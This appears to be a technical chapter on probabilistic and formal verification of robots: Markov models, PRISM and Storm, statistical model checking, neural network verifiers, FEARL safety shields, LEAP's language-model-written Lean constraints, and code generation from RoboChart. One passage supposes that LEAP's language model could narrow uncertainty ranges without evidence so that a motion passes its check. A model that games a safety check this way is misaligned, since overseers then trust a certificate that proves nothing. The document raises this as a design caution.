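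Occasional failures add up over a long task, as a surrogate model's disagreements do. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot controlled by a behaviour tree with 178 nodes searched several rooms, opened doors and moved a couch. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the behaviours did not each work 90% of the time, and even if they had, the full demonstration would have succeeded less than half the time.

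### A Markov chain for one crossing

A Markov chain is a state machine with a probability on each transition. The probabilities of the transitions out of any state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a hospital lobby. It can be crossing, blocked, arrived or stranded, where "stranded" means that somebody has to fetch it. The last two states are final.

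| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Arrived | 0.90 |
| Crossing | Blocked | 0.08 |
| Crossing | Stranded | 0.02 |
| Blocked | Crossing | 0.75 |
| Blocked | Stranded | 0.25 |

Let x be the probability that a crossing robot eventually arrives. It arrives directly with probability 0.90. With probability 0.08 it becomes blocked, and it then resumes crossing with probability 0.75. Once it is crossing again, its chance of arriving is again x, because the chain has no memory. Therefore:

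x = 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.75x

x = 0.90 / 0.94 ≈ 0.957

If the hospital requires a success probability of at least 0.95, the model satisfies the requirement. Half of the failures occur when a robot becomes stranded after a blockage (0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02), and the other half when it becomes stranded without first being blocked. Better recovery from blockages could therefore prevent at most half of the failures.

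If the robot really arrives directly with probability 0.87 and becomes blocked with probability 0.11, the result is 0.87 / (1 − 0.11 × 0.75) ≈ 0.948, and the requirement is not met. Both calculations are correct, but a difference of three crossings in a hundred changes the outcome, so the proof is only as reliable as the measured probabilities. Longer tasks are even more sensitive. In *RoboVerify* (2026), reducing the failure rate per decision from 5.7% to 1.7% raised the calculated chance of completing 20 decisions from 31% to 71%.

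The model's lack of memory is also an assumption. A bed that has blocked the robot twice will probably block it a third time, but the model still gives the robot a 75% chance of getting past. The designer can add a state for "blocked twice", but the team then has to measure more probabilities.

If the robot keeps making deliveries until it gets stranded, the probability that it eventually gets stranded is 1, however reliable it is. A requirement should therefore apply to one delivery, one shift or a fixed number of steps.

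### When the robot has a choice

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In some states, the robot can take any of several actions, each with its own transition probabilities, and the model does not specify which one it takes. A policy that specifies every choice turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

For example, a blocked robot might either wait, as before, or take a detour that reaches its destination with probability 0.85. If it always takes the detour, its overall chance of arriving is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.968. If it always waits, the chance is still 0.957. A model checker computes the highest and lowest values over all policies, here 0.968 and 0.957.

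When the robot makes the choice, the highest probability of success is what the best policy can achieve, and the checker can output that policy. When the choice represents something outside the designer's control, such as which of two programs runs first, the lowest probability of success should meet the requirement.

### Exact calculation with PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are the best-known probabilistic model checkers. In PRISM's language, the crossing robot looks like this:

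```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 crossing, 1 blocked, 2 arrived, 3 stranded
  [] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.08:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 0.75:(s'=0) + 0.25:(s'=3);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Each line beginning with square brackets gives a condition, followed by the possible next states and their probabilities. The query P=? [F s=2] calculates the probability of eventually arriving, and P>=0.95 [F s=2] checks whether that probability meets the requirement of at least 0.95. These formulas belong to PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL. The probability thresholds in FRET requirements express the same kind of condition. PRISM can also calculate expected values, such as the average time or battery charge a delivery uses.

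For a larger model, the checker sets up one equation per state and usually solves the equations by repeated approximation. The method is exact in that it covers every run instead of a sample, although *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that Storm's results have a small numerical error.

State-space explosion remains a problem. In *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, who develop PRISM, describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states per model. That was possible partly because communication protocols are very regular, and a model of a robot in a busy building may be less regular. The paper also describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software runs this kind of analysis to plan tasks as their maps change.

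Some tools can generate the PRISM model automatically. *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (Izzo, 2017) presented a belief-based agent language whose programs are translated automatically to PRISM. The programmer adds the likelihood and timing of events to the agent program. RoboTool can also generate PRISM models from RoboChart diagrams, and *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) used it to calculate the probability that a farm robot's ultraviolet lamp injures someone.

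### Simulating a sample of runs

Statistical model checking simulates many runs of the model and reports the share that satisfy the property. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. With n independent runs, the chance that this share differs from the true probability by e or more is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). To keep that chance down to d, set the two equal and solve for n:

2·exp(−2ne²) = d

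n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

| Largest error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The formula does not depend on the number of states, so the method can handle models that are too large for exact calculation.

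The formula is cautious because it has to work for any true probability, including 0.5, where estimates vary most. For the crossing robot, it guarantees only that 18,445 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability, and that margin is wider than the 0.007 gap between 0.957 and the required 0.95. In practice, an estimate near 0.957 from that many runs would usually be within about 0.003, which is close enough to decide whether the robot meets the requirement.

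The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. An error of 0.01 is too large for checking that collisions happen in fewer than one run in 1,000. If a fault occurs in one run in 10,000, it has about a 16% chance of not appearing in any of the 18,445 runs.

Simulation also handles open choices badly. A simulator has to pick one option each time, and if it picks at random, the result describes average behaviour instead of the worst case. Kwiatkowska and colleagues recommend simulation mainly for models without such choices and for properties with a time limit.

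### Checking a complete ROS 2 system

AS2FM, a tool by Henkel and colleagues, applies statistical model checking to complete ROS 2 systems. ROS 2 connects a robot's separate programs, called nodes, which each handle one job, such as reading a camera or moving an arm. Nodes broadcast data on *topics*, make short requests through *services*, and start longer tasks through *actions*, which report progress and a final result. A behaviour tree that is correct on its own can still fail if a result arrives late or another node never reacts to it.

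AS2FM combines these parts into one model in four steps:

1. **Describe the parts.** The user writes a state machine for each relevant ROS 2 node, each type of leaf in the behaviour tree, and the environment. The format is an extension of SCXML, a standard file format for state machines. AS2FM reads the tree itself from the file that the BehaviorTree.CPP library uses, so nobody has to redraw it.
2. **Turn communication into events.** A topic message becomes one event, a service becomes a request and a response, and an action becomes a goal, feedback and a result. Ticks and blackboard access also become events. An extra state machine acts as a clock for all timers.
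3. **Translate to MDPs.** Each state machine becomes an MDP in JANI, a common format for probabilistic model checkers. Each event also gets its own MDP with two states, which records whether the event is waiting for its receiver.
4. **Simulate.** SMC Storm, a statistical extension of Storm, runs the combined model and estimates the probability that the property holds.

Henkel and colleagues tested this on an assembly robot that moves a block and should recover if the block falls from its gripper. The model had 14 state machines. The property was:

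(abort → now < abort time + time limit) U (success ∨ recovery)

The robot must eventually either complete the move or start its recovery, and any abort must happen before the time limit runs out. SMC Storm estimated the probability of this at 0.499, with a maximum error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The simulated runs showed that the estimate was below 1 because the tree checked whether the block had fallen before starting to move it, but not during the move. Replacing the sequence, which had memory, with a restarting one (BehaviorTree.CPP's "ReactiveSequence") raised the estimate to 1. The verification took less than a second on a laptop processor.

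The original tree has an estimated success probability of 0.499 because the robot drops the block half the time in the model. This figure does not measure a real robot's reliability. If the robot dropped the block in only one run in 200, the estimate would be about 0.995, and an engineer could easily dismiss the difference from 1 as sampling error. Making failures more frequent in the model than in reality therefore helps to expose design faults. The final estimate of 1 is strong evidence that the repair works, but a failure rate of up to 1% is still possible at these settings.

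Henkel and colleagues also compared AS2FM with BehaVerify, using a robot that moves around a square grid to randomly placed goals. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to 110 by 110. On larger grids AS2FM was faster, and its running time grew only in proportion to the length of a side. The comparison is useful for planning but uneven, because BehaVerify checks every possible run and AS2FM does not. A 110 by 110 grid already allows about 146 million combinations of robot and goal positions.

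AS2FM's main limitation is how much of the model the user must write by hand. It uses the robot's real behaviour tree, but the user describes what each leaf and ROS 2 node does, and the translation does not check these descriptions against the code. The published translation also stores only one waiting message per event, whereas a ROS 2 topic can queue several, so a fault that depends on a long queue might not appear in the model. AS2FM outputs the simulated runs as tables of values, and Henkel and colleagues list better ways of inspecting them as future work.

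### Getting probabilities from a robot's experience

The 0.75 probability of resuming after a blockage depends on how long the robot will wait. In *OSCAR*, Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot learn how long different obstacles stay in its way. When the robot gives up and takes another route, its logs don't show when the obstacle moved. Their program is a route planner, not a model checker, but anyone estimating such a probability from a robot's logs faces the same problem.

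Suppose the robot meets five obstacles. Three move after 5, 20 and 40 seconds, and the robot gives up on the other two after 30 and 60 seconds. Leaving out the last two would suggest that every obstacle moves within 40 seconds. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, counts each obstacle for as long as the robot watched it:

- At 5 seconds, one of five obstacles moves, so 4/5 = 80% remain.
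- At 20 seconds, one of the four still under observation moves, so 80% × 3/4 = 60% remain.
- At 40 seconds, only two are still under observation and one moves, so 60% × 1/2 = 30% remain.

In one of Sahak and colleagues' simulations, the true average remaining wait was 246 seconds. The full method estimated 241 seconds, and leaving out the unfinished waits lowered the estimate to 206 seconds. Their simulations also account for a second bias, which is that robots are more likely to meet obstacles that stay for a long time. People made up 94% of the obstacles that appeared but only about 55% of those the robot encountered.

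They then tested the robot in a university atrium. In the main test of 50 trips, the experimenters placed and removed obstacles according to a simulated schedule, so the waiting times do not represent normal conditions in the atrium. In another test, with ordinary traffic, the robot usually waited for people and more often went round chairs. The language model that identified the obstacles sometimes labelled people or chairs as objects that were not there, so some waiting times are in the wrong category.

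The method corrects for unfinished waits, but the planner treats the estimated curves as exact, even after only a few observations. The method also assumes that the moment when the robot gives up is unrelated to how much longer the obstacle would have stayed. Sahak and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in a real building, for example if people linger where detours are short.

*From Sky to Soil* (2026) reports that a seed-planting robot put 47 of 50 seeds into their holes outdoors, a success rate of 94% with a 95% confidence interval from 83.8% to 97.9%. This uncertainty matters more when the robot repeats the action. If attempts are independent, the chance of planting ten seeds in a row is 54% at the measured rate, but ranges from 17% to 81% across the interval. Independence is doubtful, however, because wind caused one of the three failures and can affect several seeds in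 succession.

By contrast, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) took the transition probabilities for its model from tests and reported one probability of failure as 0.4392682626. Its example transition probabilities have only two decimal places, so most of those digits are meaningless.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range instead of a single probability. Suppose the hospital team logs 188 deliveries. The robot becomes blocked 16 times and resumes 12 times, so it starts 200 crossings in total. These counts match the probabilities in the worked example:

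| Event | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Becomes blocked | 16 of 200 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.13 |
| Becomes stranded directly | 4 of 200 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Resumes after a blockage | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.48–0.93 |

PRISM and Storm can both find the worst case within such ranges. In the worst case for this robot, it arrives directly with probability 0.85, becomes blocked with probability 0.10 and becomes stranded with probability 0.05. Once blocked, it resumes with probability 0.48. Its chance of success is then 0.85 / (1 − 0.10 × 0.48) ≈ 0.89, compared with about 0.99 in the best case. The required 0.95 lies between these values, so the data are insufficient to determine whether the robot meets the requirement.

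Even this range is slightly too narrow, because each interval has its own 5% chance of missing the true value. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the permitted chance of error among all the transitions, making every interval wider. The worst-case result is then a lower bound that holds with the chosen overall confidence.

The team could also count successful deliveries directly. There were 180 out of 188, which gives an interval of 0.92 to 0.98. This is narrower than the model's interval because the model assumes that every probability in it takes its worst value at the same time. For one robot on one route, the count is therefore better evidence, although the team would need about 2,000 deliveries at the same success rate to show that the requirement holds. The model is more useful for predicting the effect of a change,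 such as adding the detour, or for estimating something the team cannot easily observe.

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) addresses the second case with the example of a fruit-picking robot. Its operators may know that 80% of 200 past missions succeeded and that the average mission took 4.75 seconds, but not how often a particular step fails or how much energy a mission uses. Gerasimou and Zhao's program searches for transition probabilities that reproduce the known figures, then uses them to predict the energy use. Different sets of probabilities can fit the same figures, so the program keeps a range of candidates.

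Prior knowledge can also stand in for data that the team has not yet collected. In Bayesian estimation, the team states a prior estimate p₀ and the number of observations n₀ that it considers this estimate to be worth. After k successes in n new trials, the estimate becomes:

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the team expects a blocked robot to resume with probability 0.75, but in a new hospital it resumes after only 5 of 20 blockages. If the prior is worth ten observations, the estimate falls to 12.5/30 ≈ 0.42, and the overall chance of success falls to 0.931, below the requirement. If the prior were worth 1,000 observations, the estimate would be 0.74 and the robot would still meet the requirement. A report that uses this method should therefore state how much weight the prior has.

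The same rule can update a model while the robot is working. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that re-estimates how often garments snag, giving recent observations more weight. One requirement is that the probability of abandoning the task must stay below 10%. Running a model checker during dressing could be too slow, so Rafiq and colleagues use PRISM beforehand to derive a formula with the probabilities left as symbols. For the crossing robot, the formula would be a / (1 − br), where *a* is the probability of arriving directly, *b* of becoming blocked and *r* of resuming. The robot then only needs to insert the latest estimates.

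Intervals can also model missed detections. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) gives the detector a range of detection probabilities for each state of the model so that, with a chosen confidence, the calculated safety does not exceed the real system's. The team still has to collect detection data in the conditions where the robot will work, because an interval measured in a bright corridor does not apply to a dark one.

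## Verifying robots that use neural networks

In the calculations above, a neural network is a detector that sometimes errs, and readable rules choose the robot's actions. In many newer robots, a network also chooses the actions. A proof about a surrogate model that approximates it may not hold for the network itself. The alternatives are to check the network directly or to design the robot so that its safety depends on a part small enough to check.

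### The question a network verifier answers

A network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. For the delivery robot, the region could be all sensor readings with an obstacle less than 0.2 metres ahead, and the forbidden output could be "drive forward". If the verifier finds such an input, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the network never gives a forbidden output for inputs in that region.

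Most leading tools use bound propagation, which starts from the ranges of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, ranges that must contain each layer's outputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of the two. Each neuron's value lies between −2 and 2, so the simplest method concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. But the output equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is too wide because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

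Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 3. A range that reaches 4 cannot prove this, so the verifier splits the region and tries again. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, one neuron lies between −1 and 2 and the other between −2 and 1, so the output is at most 3. The other half gives the same limit, which completes the proof. Better methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs and would not need the split here. On larger networks they also have to split, and every split can double the number of cases. Verification is NP-complete for networks with ReLU neurons, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, so all known methods can take exponentially long on some of these networks.

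### Why vision-language-action models are out of reach

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of an annual competition that shows what the tools can handle. One classic benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The competition's vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers removed layers to make them easier to check. Vision-language-action models are also transformers, but even SmolVLA, a small one, has a backbone of about 256 million parameters.

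Transformers are harder to check than simpler networks of the same size because, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and then apply another nonlinear function. Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools must fit the weights and bounds on a single graphics processor, and one very wide layer can need 4 GB for its weights alone.

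Large networks can sometimes be checked, however. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checking the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2 in about 18 seconds per input. But such checks cover only small changes to one input. In a competition benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

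Verifying that a robot always stops for people means checking its response to every possible image with a person in its path. No simple range of pixel values describes those images, and a program that could identify all of them would already be a perfect person detector. A faster verifier would therefore not be enough, because nobody can specify precisely which images it should check.

The tools' answers can also be wrong. The winning tool in the competition's main track settled 3,164 cases with one incorrect result, but another highly ranked tool had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to a boundary can give different outputs in different software.

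Some robotics papers use "verifier" more loosely. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), a verifier is a learned network that scores how well proposed actions match an instruction. Picking the best-scoring action may improve a robot's performance, but it doesn't prove anything about the action.

### A small network inside a checked tree

If a network has few possible inputs, a program can try them all. Serbinowska and colleagues did this in BehaVerify with a drone that flies between random goals on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. A standard path-search algorithm would normally choose the drone's direction, but they trained a network with 1,000 neurons to do it and placed the network in a leaf of the behaviour tree.

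The network's inputs are the drone's two coordinates and the goal's two coordinates, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify runs the network on each one and records the outputs in a table. The model checker uses this table, so it doesn't have to analyse the network's neurons. The check covers the closed loop, in which the network outputs a move, the move changes the drone's position, and the new position becomes part of the network's next input.

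Serbinowska and colleagues compared two networks of the same size on two properties: the drone must never enter an obstacle, and it must eventually reach its goal from any point in any run, unless the goal lies on an obstacle.

| Accuracy on the training data | Never enters an obstacle | Always reaches its goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Holds (0.87 s) | Holds (9.24 s) |
| 0.9995 | Holds (0.95 s) | Fails (33.15 s) |

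The second network is wrong on only one training example in 2,000, and none of its mistakes steers the drone into an obstacle. But in the counterexample, it outputs an action that leaves the drone where it is. A network of this kind always produces the same output for the same input. Since neither the position nor the goal has changed, it outputs the same action at every later tick, and the drone never moves again. A path-search program that made the same mistake would get stuck in the same way, but a random error, such as a missed detection, might not recur on the next attempt.

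The tree can include a fallback for when the network chooses no action. In an earlier version of the example, in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025), the tree requests a new target. This keeps the drone moving, but the drone abandons some targets it could have reached. A delivery robot would do better to fall back on ordinary path search.

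The work of tabulating a network depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the network's size. A 20 by 20 grid needs 160,000 rows. The 2025 study went up to 6.25 million inputs, for a 50 by 50 grid. For larger inputs, it also offered the option of writing the network's arithmetic into the model with a fixed number of digits. Users must choose enough digits themselves to avoid an overflow, which would make the modelled network behave differently from the real one.

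The table describes the network as it ran on the computer that built it. A team worried about rounding differences could put the table on the robot in place of the network, since 10,000 rows need very little memory. The table would still not cover positions between grid squares.

### A small safety network behind a large model

Tabulation soon becomes impractical for real sensors. A laser scan with 11 distances, each rounded to one of ten values, has 100 billion possible combinations of values. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore keeps the sensor readings continuous and uses a very small network to handle them.

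FEARL divides the policy between two networks. A large controller, which can be a vision-language-action model, condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context vector, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module chooses the action from this vector and the safety sensor readings. The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 2,000 parameters in the version that uses SmolVLA.

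People can interpret the safety sensors' readings, so they can write rules about them. An indoor robot measures 11 laser distances across the half-circle in front of it and has five rules for when an obstacle is within 0.2 metres. If the obstacle is on the left, for example, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. If it is straight ahead, the robot must not drive forward.

The controller still influences every action through the context vector, and nobody can predict which vectors it will produce. Corsi and colleagues therefore require the safety module to satisfy the rules for *every* possible context vector. If it does, it will not choose a forbidden action even when the controller misinterprets the instruction or detects an open corridor where there is none, though the robot may still go to the wrong room.

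Training does not produce a network that obeys the rules for every input. Each input combines sensor readings with a context vector. A verifier called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into boxes and looks for those in which the module is safe. The boxes it finds form the certified region. When an input falls in this region, the robot carries out the module's action unchanged. Otherwise, a shield checks the action against the rules and replaces it if it is forbidden.

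| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

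With the shield, no violations occurred in any of the four cases. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is true in three of the cases, but with SmolVLA, replacing about one action in 90 reduced the success rate by 12 percentage points. The shield guarantees only that the replacement action is allowed, so the action may not help the robot complete its task.

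The certified share can be misleadingly high because it includes inputs to which no rule applies. The outdoor robot, for example, must not drive towards the edge of a 16-metre square when it is within two metres of that edge. Its ten rules together cover a quarter of the possible positions and headings, and any network would be safe on the rest. The uncertified 17.3% could therefore make up more than two-thirds of the inputs to which a rule applies.

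Because ε-ProVe relies on samples, its certificate is also probabilistic and therefore weaker than a model checker's result. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule, and the shield does not act in that region. If the indoor robot encountered all inputs equally often, that limit would allow about two violations in an episode of 500 steps. A robot that spends most of its time in a few situations could commit more violations, or none.

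Having the shield check every action against five rules about distances would take almost no computation and would catch the remaining violations too. Corsi and colleagues are thinking of harder cases, in which actions are continuous and constraints numerous, so finding a safe replacement at every step takes too long. They also want to know before deployment how much the robot depends on its shield, which they cannot learn from the shield alone.

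A shield also needs at least one permitted action to choose from. The simulated indoor robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward. When obstacles are close on both sides, the five rules forbid all three actions, so no safety module or shield could obey the rules. This is the same kind of conflict as in the dressing robot's requirements, and a realisability check would find it. Adding a "stop" action would resolve it.

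Corsi and colleagues also tested a variant on a real wheeled robot in a small room, running 18 episodes with the shield and 18 without. The robot reached its goal in 11 episodes in each condition. It collided in 5 episodes without the shield and in none with it, though 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%. In one failure, the positioning system gave the robot a wrong location. The robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, as intended, because the shield uses only the laser distances.

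### A language model that writes rules for a checker

FEARL's rules are about distances and positions, and stay the same from task to task. Picking up a cup also requires rules about grip and weight, which differ for every object. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, have a language model write these rules for each task, in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. The process works like this:

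1. Perception software estimates quantities such as the cup's position, and records each as a range.
2. The language model writes constraints that describe all valid ways to do the task. They cover the goal, the physics and the robot's limits, and draw on a library of physical laws. Lean rejects constraints that mix up units.
3. A solver, which uses no language model, searches for a motion that satisfies the constraints. Preferences such as speed only affect which valid motion it picks.
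4. A verifier checks the motion against every constraint, for all values within the estimated ranges and for small errors in carrying it out. The robot moves only if the motion passes.

The constraint against dropping the cup shows how the check works. A gripper presses on the cup from two sides with force N. Friction allows each side to carry up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, and together they must support the cup's weight, its mass m times gravity g:

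2μN ≥ mg

Suppose the robot plans to grip with 5 newtons, μ is 0.5, and perception puts the mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. The verifier subtracts the right side from the left and looks for the lowest possible result. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges, and the lowest result comes from the heaviest cup:

2 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.40 × 9.81 ≈ 1.08

This is above zero, so the grip is strong enough for every mass in the range. If μ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest result would be 3 − 3.92 = −0.92, and the verifier would not certify the motion. The grip might still hold, because the true value of μ might be 0.45. The solver could look for a firmer grip, and 7 newtons would be enough.

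If the ranges are too wide for a certificate, LEAP can instead test the motion on random values from those ranges and report how often the motion passes. The user decides whether this estimate is good enough to let the robot move.

Fan and colleagues demonstrate the method with a glass cup that the robot must keep upright. When the cup is empty, the constraints allow the robot to grip the rim, the handle or the side. Adding water doubles the estimated mass. To keep the cup level, the gripper would then have to reach 26 mm down from the rim instead of 13 mm, and a handle grip would need 43 mm on a bar only 23 mm long. The constraints therefore allow only the side grip. An operator set some of the grasps and part of the lift, so the demonstration was not a fully verified run.

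### How well LEAP performs

Fan and colleagues compared LEAP with other systems on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO rearranges familiar tasks so that memorised movements fail, RoboDojo has 42 tasks for two arms, and RoboCasa365 has 50 target tasks in kitchens.

| Benchmark | LEAP | Best other system listed | Language model controlling the arm directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 95.0% | 87.0% | 48.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
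| RoboDojo | 73.8% | 70.2% | 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| RoboCasa365 | 90.1% | 85.6% | Not listed |

The LIBERO-PRO result is the clearest evidence for the method, because all the systems tested there used Claude Opus 5.5. But much of the gain came from a second attempt. LEAP succeeded on 61.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, and one round of replanning corrected 67 of its 77 failures. On RoboDojo, LEAP's lead of 3.6 points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about four points for 420 episodes.

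RoboDojo also shows the limits of certification. LEAP carried out only motions that Lean had formally certified, but still failed in 26% of episodes. Some of those failures may be episodes in which no motion passed the check, which the benchmark also counts as failures.

A real robot arm had to put a ball into a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. LEAP succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, succeeded in 5. LEAP usually uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its language model, so part of the gap may come from the difference in language models rather than the method.

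Fan and colleagues then recorded 30 motions in which a person controlled the arm, half of them successful. Before the robot repeated each motion, LEAP and GPT-6 Astra had to predict whether it would succeed. LEAP was right about all 30 and GPT-6 Astra about 2. GPT-6 Astra's score is strangely low, because answering "success" every time would have given 15 correct predictions, and reversing its answers would have given about 28 if it answered yes or no each time. This suggests a problem with how it interpreted the question or how the researchers scored its answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra's judgement. LEAP's result is good evidence that its constraints separate success from failure on these three tasks, although 30 correct answers still allow an error rate of up to 9.5%.

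The constraints can also be too strict. In a separate test on recorded demonstrations from another robot, the check rejected 58 because of corrupt recordings, out-of-range values and misplaced labels. Video was available for 28 of the rejected demonstrations, and all 28 had succeeded.

### What each approach leaves unproved

| | Network in a checked tree | FEARL | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | Every run of the tree and network on the grid | One action at a time, for most sensor readings | One planned motion at a time |
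| What it takes for granted about perception | The drone knows its square and its goal | The laser distances are correct | The true values lie within the estimated ranges |
| Contact physics | Not modelled | Not modelled | Modelled with simplified laws |
| Who writes the rules | A person | A person | A language model, for each task |

Only the tree's check covers long-run behaviour, such as whether the robot ever reaches its goal. A robot using FEARL could obey all its rules while turning back and forth between two obstacles, and LEAP could certify a series of motions that never completes a longer job.

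FEARL's safety depends on the laser, not the camera. On the real robot, when a laser ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of three metres. A surface that reflects too little light, such as a glass door, could therefore look like open space. The software also averages each distance over three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If someone steps right in front of the robot, the average stays too high until the older scans drop out, which can take up to half a second.

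The laser scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a tabletop above that plane or a step down below it. Corsi and colleagues point out that a rule such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table also cannot be written in terms of distances. A person could write that rule for LEAP, but applying it would depend on recognising the glass and the edge in the camera images.

**Contact physics.** LEAP's certificate assumes that contact follows the laws in its library and that the arm moves as commanded. LEAP checks a motion only at selected points, and the values it puts into the laws can be wrong. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that mass, friction and the exact shape of a contact cannot be determined from still images, since two objects can look the same and behave differently. The friction value will therefore often be an assumption. If the cup in the example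 is wet and μ is really 0.3, the 5-newton grip that passed the check at μ = 0.5 will let it slip.

**Missing rules.** LEAP adds no constraints beyond those the language model writes and the laws it uses. If the model leaves out a vase next to the cup, a motion that knocks over the vase can still pass the check. When no motion passes, the model may revise its estimates and constraints, but not the goals. It could then get a motion certified by narrowing a range without new evidence. A team should therefore record these revisions and have a person approve any that make the check easier to pass.

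People forget rules too, but a team can review FEARL's five rules once, while LEAP produces new ones for every task, too many for anyone to review in a busy kitchen. The team can instead test for missing rules. For each hazard on its list, it can record or simulate a motion that causes the harm, such as sweeping the arm through the vase, and submit it to the check. If the motion passes, a rule is missing or an estimate is wrong.

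## Making sure the running robot matches the model

Each of the checks described so far assumes something about the running robot. BehaVerify assumes that nothing changes during a tick, and LEAP assumes that the arm moves as commanded. The real robot runs code that may differ from the model, on hardware that takes time to respond, in a building where the assumptions may not hold. Before deployment, a team can reduce these differences by generating the code from the model and testing that both follow the same rules. Once the robot is in use, monitors can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

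### Generating code from the model

A programmer who turns a verified diagram into a program by hand can introduce errors that the proof never covered. RoboTool avoids this step by deriving both a CSP model for the FDR checker and a C++ program from the same RoboChart diagram. The program repeats a cycle:

1. **Sense.** Read the sensors and record events, such as an obstacle on the left.
2. **Execute.** Follow transitions until no more apply.
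3. **Actuate.** Send the new commands to the motors.

RoboChart's developers tried this on a small wheeled robot that explores an arena, avoids obstacles and stops on command. The robot uses its odometer to judge whether it is stuck, so one of the four requirements was that it read the odometer immediately after detecting an obstacle. In an early version of the model, FDR found a run in which the robot began to turn before taking the reading, so it could have relied on an old value. The designers moved the reading and gave it a deadline. The final model satisfied all four requirements, and each check took a couple of seconds.

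The generated code then ran in a simulator and on two types of physical robot. In the reported trials the robots behaved as required, but only after adjustments. An infrared beacon disturbed the proximity sensors and made the robots avoid obstacles that did not exist, so the developers filtered the readings. They also had to set the turning time separately for the simulation and each type of robot. FDR could not have found either problem, because the model contains only an "obstacle" event and a constant for the turning time.

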